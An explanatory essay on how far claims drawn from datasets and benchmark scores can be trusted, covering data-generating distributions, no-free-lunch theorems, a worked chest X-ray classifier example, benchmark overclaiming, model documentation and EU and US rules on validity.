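In a 2024 *Nature* essay, reprinted in Scientific American as *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter argued that outside a few special cases, probabilities are human judgements and do not estimate any true quantity. Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, replied that probability is no more fictitious than straight lines or angles. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth isn't flat, but geometry is still useful. People can make decisions with a mathematical model, check its predictions against reality and improve it where the two differ.

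Gelman's reply also applies to Höltgen and Williamson, who answer that people need to know where an idealisation fails. They accept data-generating distributions for stable settings such as gambling, and Spiegelhalter adds large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. Höltgen and Williamson also allow that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless. This is a considerable concession because so many models now work with text.

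Finite populations are idealised too. Nobody has a list of everyone who will apply for a loan in the next 10 years, and who applies will depend partly on the lender's own decisions. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested thinking of a dataset as a sample from a hypothetical infinite population, which *Random Variables aren't Random* (2025) interprets as a mathematical approximation to a finite one. The approximation is often excellent. For a random sample of 1,000 with an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.949 percentage points if the population is infinite and 0.948 if it has a million members. The approximation is much worse for a population of 2,000, where the correct figure is 0.67, and it is almost no help for a group of three borrowers. A data-generating distribution is therefore easier to defend in claims about an average over many people than as the source of one person's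 "true" risk.

A more serious difficulty for Höltgen and Williamson is that counting bad draws can't show that they are unlikely without some notion of chance. On the frequentist view, a probability is the proportion of times something would happen if the same situation were repeated endlessly. This makes sense for random selection from a list, which anyone can repeat, but nobody can rerun a country's loan market for 2026.

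On the subjective view, a probability expresses a degree of belief. Suppose a lender thinks the order of loans carries no information, so that "default, repay, repay" is exactly as probable as "repay, repay, default". The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti called such a sequence exchangeable. He proved in 1931 that if the sequence could continue forever, the lender should act as if each loan defaulted independently with the same unknown probability. The distribution then comes from the lender's own judgement, and the conclusions are only as good as that judgement. For example, a lender who expects a recession should not treat early and late loans as interchangeable.

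Spiegelhalter concludes that acting as if probability existed is often useful. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, objects that de Finetti did not regard probability as a convenient fiction. De Finetti denied that probabilities are properties of the world, but thought that coherent beliefs had to follow the rules of probability. This disagreement matters little to someone reading a test score, who on either view needs a reason to think that the sampled cases resemble the others. Berk and Freedman made much the same point in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012), warning that statistical technique achieves little without a deep understanding of how the data came about.

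### No free lunch

Even if the distribution exists and the sample is drawn fairly, a learning method has to favour some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, formalise this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the previous days' bowls tasted.

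There are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction, however clever, gives these results:

| Wrong predictions | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time, even one that always predicts the opposite of what happened the day before. This is because, for a given method, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history.

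Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Critics replied that this average gives every possible history equal weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. For example, after 1,000 tasty breakfasts in a row, half of the histories that remain possible have a bad breakfast the next day. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept this weighting, but they keep a weaker conclusion, that no method using only data can succeed in every situation where some other method would.

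They add that many standard methods require the user to choose a class of models as well as supply data. Suppose the best linear rule for classifying X-rays has an error of 12%. With enough i.i.d. images, a method that picks the linear rule with the fewest training errors will find one with an error close to 12%. This justifies the method relative to linear rules, but it doesn't show that 12% is good or that another class would do no better. Höltgen and Williamson's theorem is also relative to a class, since its bound depends on h. The choice of class has to be based on knowledge of the subject.

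If evaluators draw test cases at random from a finite collection, a finished model's error on them is evidence about its error on the rest, even if the labels follow no pattern. Nickel (2024), in *No free delivery service*, argues that this no longer holds when developers gather whatever data a social system produces. For example, a film service with 1,000 users and 10,000 films has 10 million possible user-film pairs, but it might have ratings for only 100,000 of them, mostly for popular films that users chose or the service recommended.

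Nickel calls a test valid if its result is probably close to the true error, allowing for every possible world that fits the data and the assumptions. Nickel then proves that, for most of such a system, no test on data of this kind is valid without strong assumptions, even if people's tastes follow fairly regular patterns and evaluators reweight the data. However, the result depends on giving every pair of user and film equal weight, which is a demanding target. Few people care whether a service could predict their opinion of every obscure film. A test would have a better chance of being valid for the films that users are likely to consider.

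### A population and a period

Höltgen and Williamson expect their proposal to affect evaluation more than training, because developers already choose training methods by how well the resulting models score. They consider the claim "the classifier has an error of 10%" incomplete until someone specifies the patients and years it refers to. People who believe in data-generating distributions need the same details, since one hospital's distribution in 2023 may differ from the whole country's in 2026.

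If the error later rises to 15%, one side will say the distribution has shifted and the other that the new patients differ from the old ones. Both will have to look at the patients, scanners and labels to find out why.

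## How should a claim that rests on a dataset be qualified?

The claim "the classifier has an error of 10%" becomes checkable when it names the patients and the years the data cover. The other evidence it needs depends on how broadly it is meant to apply. The same 900 correct answers out of 1,000 could be used to support a statement about those images, a forecast for another hospital or a general claim about medical AI, and these need very different evidence.

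### Five claims from one score

Freiesleben and Zezulka rank the conclusions people draw from a score by boldness, and the bolder ones need more assumptions. The table applies this idea to the X-ray classifier.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It classified 900 of these 1,000 images correctly | The labels and the scoring are right | A second check of the labels, published code and settings |
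| It will be right on about 90% of further images from the same source | The images are independent of the model, i.i.d. and numerous enough | A record of how people chose the images, a test set nobody used for tuning, a margin of error |
| It is better than a rival | The difference is not luck, and the order holds on other relevant datasets | Both models' results on the same images, then on several other datasets |
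| It will be right on about 90% of images at a named hospital next year | The hospital's patients, scanners, labels and working methods resemble those in the test | Labels for a random sample of the hospital's own images, with repeat checks |
| It is good at reading chest X-rays | The images, labels and scoring rule capture what reading chest X-rays involves | Tests on other diseases and hospitals, and an argument from radiology about what the skill consists of |

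Liao and colleagues separate external validity from internal validity, which concerns problems within a single dataset and scoring rule. The first two claims depend on internal validity, and the last two depend on external validity as well. "Better than a rival" can be either kind of claim, depending on whether it means better on this dataset or better at the job.

Even a claim limited to one benchmark can be wrong. Machine translation researchers often use BLEU, a score that compares a system's output with a human translation. Liao and colleagues report that changing BLEU's settings can move a system's score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard differed by 0.14. In CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, a tenth of the test images had duplicates in the training set.

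A claim to be "state of the art" usually rests on the highest average over several datasets. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten benchmarks with public leaderboards for three other things readers might expect of the better model: a difference large enough to matter, an advantage on most tasks and a lead that survives the removal of a dataset. At least one of these was missing in more than half of the comparisons between top models. For example, a model that scores 12 points higher than its rival on one dataset and 1 point lower on each of nine others has an average 0.3 points higher. It would be true to say that this model has the "highest average on these ten datasets", but a user with a task like one of those nine should choose the rival.

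Researchers also say that a method "generalises well", which can mean two things. Liao and colleagues call it "algorithm transfer" when one method's advantage over older methods reappears on another dataset, and "learning problem transfer" when methods in general improve on the second dataset as they improve on the first. Evidence about one method can't establish learning problem transfer, and most papers have little evidence even for algorithm transfer. In a random sample of 103 benchmark papers from 2016 to 2021, more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

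A claim about a named setting requires a test that matches the moment of use, as the sepsis alerts showed. Liao and colleagues report a similar case, in which classifiers for collapsed lungs relied on the chest drains of patients who were already being treated. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant groups.

A randomised trial like the Swedish one on mammography gives stronger evidence about a setting, but only for the outcome it measured. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries of medical records save doctors time. That trial would not show that the summaries preserve the meaning of the records, since a summary can turn "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". They cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented statements and 47% left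 out clinically relevant information, although the average potential for harm was low.

Claims about a general ability depend on construct validity, which is sometimes easy to defend. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina, so Mukundan and colleagues consider retinal photographs a sound basis for detecting it. In their contrasting example, a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, access to GPT-4 improved results in mathematics practice. When the researchers took it away, those students did worse than students who had never had it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm. The practice scores accurately measured assisted work, but using them to measure learning would have led to the wrong conclusion.

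The scoring rule can also measure the ability poorly. The ImageNet competition gave models five guesses per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model could guess the correct breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get full marks. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get no marks, even if the photograph showed a dog on a street.

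### Narrowing a claim until the evidence fits

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. The researcher then repeats these steps for the narrower conclusion.

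They apply this to the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition to predict six outcomes in the lives of American 15-year-olds. Researchers had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years, and entrants submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent or carer had lost a job. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable.

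The competition was well run, and the entrants could not see the final test data, so the low scores are good evidence about similar families. The wider conclusion needs more evidence. The families were poorer than average and lived in large cities, and adolescence is an unsettled time of life. Another study, of people in their forties, scored 0.53 when predicting hourly wages. The data also had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families, too few to rule out a better model. Researchers who interviewed 40 of the families found causes that the survey had missed. For example, one pupil had done better than predicted because of support from people outside the immediate family.

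Once qualified, the claim is that many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but probably not well with the data usually available, especially for young people in marginalised groups. This is much weaker than "life is unpredictable", but a government considering a model to decide which families get help still has reason to expect many mistakes about individuals.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same procedure to ImageNet. They drop claims about absolute error rates on other images and keep claims about the ranking of models, which has held up better on new datasets.

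### Rewriting "90% accurate at detecting pneumonia"

Suppose the disease in the X-ray example is pneumonia, and the company advertises its classifier as "90% accurate at detecting pneumonia". The phrase confuses overall accuracy with the share of pneumonia cases detected. A program that never reported pneumonia would detect no cases, yet it would be 80% accurate on the company's test set.

The table shows how to build a better claim one step at a time, assuming that the company drew 1,100 images at random from one hospital and dropped 100 because two radiologists disagreed about them.

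| What the step adds | Wording |
|---|---|
| The result | The classifier agreed with two radiologists on 900 of 1,000 chest X-rays. |
| Population and period | The X-rays came from 1,000 adults at Hospital A in 2025. |
| Margin | For similar patients there, its accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. |
| Each kind of error | It flagged 90% of patients with pneumonia (±4 points) and cleared 90% of those without it (±2 points). |
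| Subgroups | It was right on 95% of images of standing patients (±1.5 points) but only 70% of bedside images (±6 points). |
| Prevalence | One patient in five had pneumonia, and 69% of the flags were correct. If only one in 50 had it, about 16% would be correct, provided both rates in the fourth row stayed the same. |
| Known gaps | The test left out children, other hospitals and 100 images on which the radiologists disagreed. |
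| When the claim lapses | These figures no longer apply after a change of scanner, software version or definition of pneumonia, or if more than 40% of images come from the bedside. They expire after a year in any case. |

"Agreed with two radiologists" is a weaker claim than "was right about pneumonia", because both radiologists can be wrong in the same way. To use the stronger wording, the company would need a better standard, such as follow-up scans or the patient's later diagnosis.

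The company can limit the uncertainty caused by the 100 dropped images. If the classifier was wrong about all of them, its accuracy on the full 1,100 was 900 / 1,100, or 82%. If it was right about all of them, its accuracy was 1,000 / 1,100, or 91%. "Between 82% and 91%, depending on the unclear images" is more useful to a buyer than a general warning that the data may be unrepresentative. The company can't calculate a similar range for children, because the test provides no data on how many there will be or how the classifier does on them.

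The 40% limit comes from the subgroup results. Overall accuracy is 95% minus 25 points times the share of bedside images, so it falls to 85% when that share reaches 40%. A hospital that needed at least 88% accuracy would set the limit at 28%. Both limits assume that accuracy within each group stays the same. The claim has an expiry date because that accuracy can change without anyone noticing.

A buyer at Hospital B still has no direct evidence about the hospital's patients. But with the rewritten claim, unlike the original advertisement, the buyer knows to first count bedside images and find out how common pneumonia is there, then label a random sample.

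### How papers word their claims

Overstated claims are rarely false outright. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project that scores exaggeration in machine learning papers, defines overstatement as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's evidence supports.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise presenting benchmarks as measures of general ability. One example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tests. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licences and whether models still had room to improve. The remaining eight or nine tasks were all in English, and half of the main ones tested inference. In 2021, when Microsoft's model DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, the company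 called this a milestone towards general AI.

Raji and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet, whose creators wrote of covering the "image world". In an analysis of the images' locations, 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more images or tasks would help, because every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices. They would still use benchmarks for specific tasks but study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing errors or writing test cases that systematically cover a skill.

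Freiesleben and Zezulka are less pessimistic. People use general-purpose models for far more tasks than anyone can test, so a measure of an underlying ability would be valuable if it predicted performance on many of them. But such a measure would need a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and they doubt that theories of human thinking carry over to language models. The two papers disagree about whether a benchmark could ever support a claim of general ability, but neither supports making that claim from current benchmarks.

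Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, in *The worst of both worlds*, compare machine learning with psychology, a field in which many well-known findings have failed to replicate. Psychologists often write about "people" after studying students at Western universities. Machine learning researchers similarly use terms such as "reading comprehension" for tests that a model may pass without using the passage it was given.

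Their more serious complaint is that many claims in both fields can't be refuted. If a paper reports 95% accuracy on a benchmark and nobody has said exactly what population the benchmark represents, no new sample can refute the result. If a critic collects new images and finds 85%, defenders can reply that the images come from a different population. Recht and colleagues could rebuild ImageNet only because its makers had described their method in some detail, and even then researchers argued about whether the new images matched the old ones.

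Another reason to qualify a claim, besides modesty, is that it becomes easier to prove wrong. "90% accurate on adult X-rays at Hospital A in 2025" is narrower than the advertised claim, but anyone with access to the hospital's records could test the classifier on another 1,000 of those X-rays. If it got only 850 right, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. This broad wording became more common over the period.

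Details that would let a reader narrow the claim are often missing. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, is tested without a reasoning mode, tools or web search and does badly at diagnosis. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it.

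They also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time, using Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers gave no test date, so the researchers estimated it. For the 746 papers that did give one and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper therefore tested a model that was behind the best available, but how far behind is uncertain.

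These figures describe how the conclusions are worded, not whether they are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so some of the broad conclusions may be true. Broad conclusions are also riskier when they are negative. If one model diagnoses a set of cases correctly, some AI can diagnose those cases, but if it fails, a better model or the same one with a search tool may still succeed.

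### Datasheets, model cards and checklists

Authors can record these details in standard documents such as datasheets and model cards. A datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018, accompanies a dataset and explains why its makers built it, how they chose the cases and what they left out. A model card, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues soon afterwards, accompanies a trained model and lists its intended uses, test data and results for different groups. In the X-ray example, the datasheet should report the 100 dropped images, and the model card should report the low accuracy on bedside images.

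In psychology, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed in 2017 that every paper include a statement of constraints on generality. Authors would name the people, materials and procedures for which they expect the finding to hold, and explain why. The X-ray company might write that it expects similar accuracy at other hospitals that use the same scanner and X-ray most patients standing, but has no basis for predicting accuracy on children. Such a statement commits authors to more than a list of limitations would, because a failed replication within the stated limits counts against their claim.

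Medicine has the most detailed rules. Gringras and Salahshoor list the main ones, which differ by type of study:

| Type of study | Reporting standard |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a diagnostic test | STARD-AI |
| Model that predicts a clinical outcome | TRIPOD+AI, or TRIPOD-LLM for language models |
| Early use of a system by clinicians | DECIDE-AI |
| Plan for a clinical trial | SPIRIT-AI |
| Report of a clinical trial | CONSORT-AI |

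A study of the 1,000 X-rays would follow STARD-AI. A later trial would follow CONSORT-AI, under which researchers report the version of the system, how staff worked with it and what errors it made. None of these standards covers the most common kind of study in the audit, in which researchers test an existing language model on a set of questions. Gringras and Salahshoor have drafted a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for such studies.

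There is much more advice to write these documents than evidence about their effect. Templates are available, but disclosure has not become routine. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score in the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40. Counting disclosures also doesn't show whether people who read a model card draw more careful conclusions than people who don't.

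### The Validity Case

A datasheet or model card gives information but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Mukundan and colleagues propose a stronger document, the Validity Case, for AI systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. For each claim that a decision depends on, the organisation must explain what the claim means, why the evidence supports it, what could undermine it and why it applies to the people concerned. The document also states who responds to challenges, who can suspend the system and which changes require a new assessment.

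The main example is an employer who wants to reject job applicants automatically with a model that predicts whether someone will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The plan depends on three claims: that the prediction works for applicants, that it reveals something about their character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

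The test results don't fully support any of these claims. They cover only people the employer hired, so they don't show how well the model does on the kind of applicant the employer used to turn away. Staying in a job also depends on working conditions and other offers, so even a perfect prediction of who stays would not measure diligence. The employer has not compared the new policy with any other way of hiring. Under the proposal, an assessor would make the employer stop using the scores as evidence of character, including in the reasons it gives to applicants. The assessor would also not allow automatic rejection until there was evidence for the other two claims.

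An assessment can lead to one of four findings:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful but lacks evidence | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend its use and review past decisions |

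According to Mukundan and colleagues, the company that supplies a system has to show what the system can do, and the organisation that uses it has to show that this evidence applies locally. In the X-ray example, the company would report the 70% accuracy on bedside images, and the hospital would have to track how many such images it takes.

Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the Validity Case improves decisions, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. The outcome would depend on whether the assessors know the subject, have access to the evidence and are free to say no. Mukundan and colleagues also leave the required standard of evidence to judgement, because it depends on how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. Two assessors could therefore reach different findings on the same file.

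### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medicine. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must suit the people the system is intended to be used on and take account of the place and setting. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent.

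The Act sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, and a single one would make little sense. A dataset from Hospital A may be sufficiently representative for a classifier sold only to that hospital, but not for one sold across Europe. A provider can therefore make the rule somewhat less demanding by narrowing the system's intended purpose, since a narrower purpose needs less varied data. The drawback is a smaller market, or a customer who uses the system outside its stated purpose.

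Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed it shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules on high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For systems that are part of regulated products, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028, and the Council of the EU specifies 2 August. An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. A guide from the Knowledge Centre Data & Society says some requirements may be limited for products already covered by safety laws that give equal protection.

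In one case, the Act goes further and bans a use partly because the inference is scientifically weak. Since February 2025, it has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if the system's data is representative. Mukundan and colleagues note that the Act's preamble cites the scientific limitations of such systems.

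In the United States, MEASURE 2.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. As Mukundan and colleagues describe it, the accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity, and discusses how hard it is to measure qualities such as honesty through proxies. It also recommends recording assumptions and planning how to respond if the system is used outside the tested conditions. This guidance is closer to the ladder of claims than Article 10 is, but it is voluntary.

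### Too many caveats, or too little effect

The rewritten X-ray claim has more uses than the original, despite the objection that nobody can learn from someone else's test if every result holds only for one hospital in one year. Hospital A can decide whether to keep using the classifier, Hospital B knows what to check before buying it, and another company can try to beat its 70% on bedside images. Qualifying does remove some claims, such as "good at reading chest X-rays", because 1,000 images and one disease never supported them.

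The objection is fairer against indiscriminate caveats, because a list of 30 possible weaknesses can hide the two that matter. A caveat is worth including if it could change what a reader does, and it is more useful with a size or direction, such as the range of 82% to 91% for the unclear images. A qualified claim can still be short enough for an advertisement, as in "Agreed with radiologists on about 90% of adult X-rays at one hospital in 2025, but on only 70% of bedside images".

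The opposite objection is that disclaimers change nothing, because people remember the headline and skip the limitations. This is partly right, since a paragraph near the end of a paper can't correct an abstract that mentions only "AI". Mukundan and colleagues also expect limits stated only in technical documents to have little influence on how people use a system.

Researchers should state the limit in the claim itself, and it should also appear in whatever people consult when they act on the claim. An abstract can name the model, the date and the settings in one sentence. The hospital's software can display a warning on every bedside image, and its contract can require a new test when the company updates the classifier. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce their checklist and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure. These measures are untested, but they don't depend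 on readers remembering a disclaimer.
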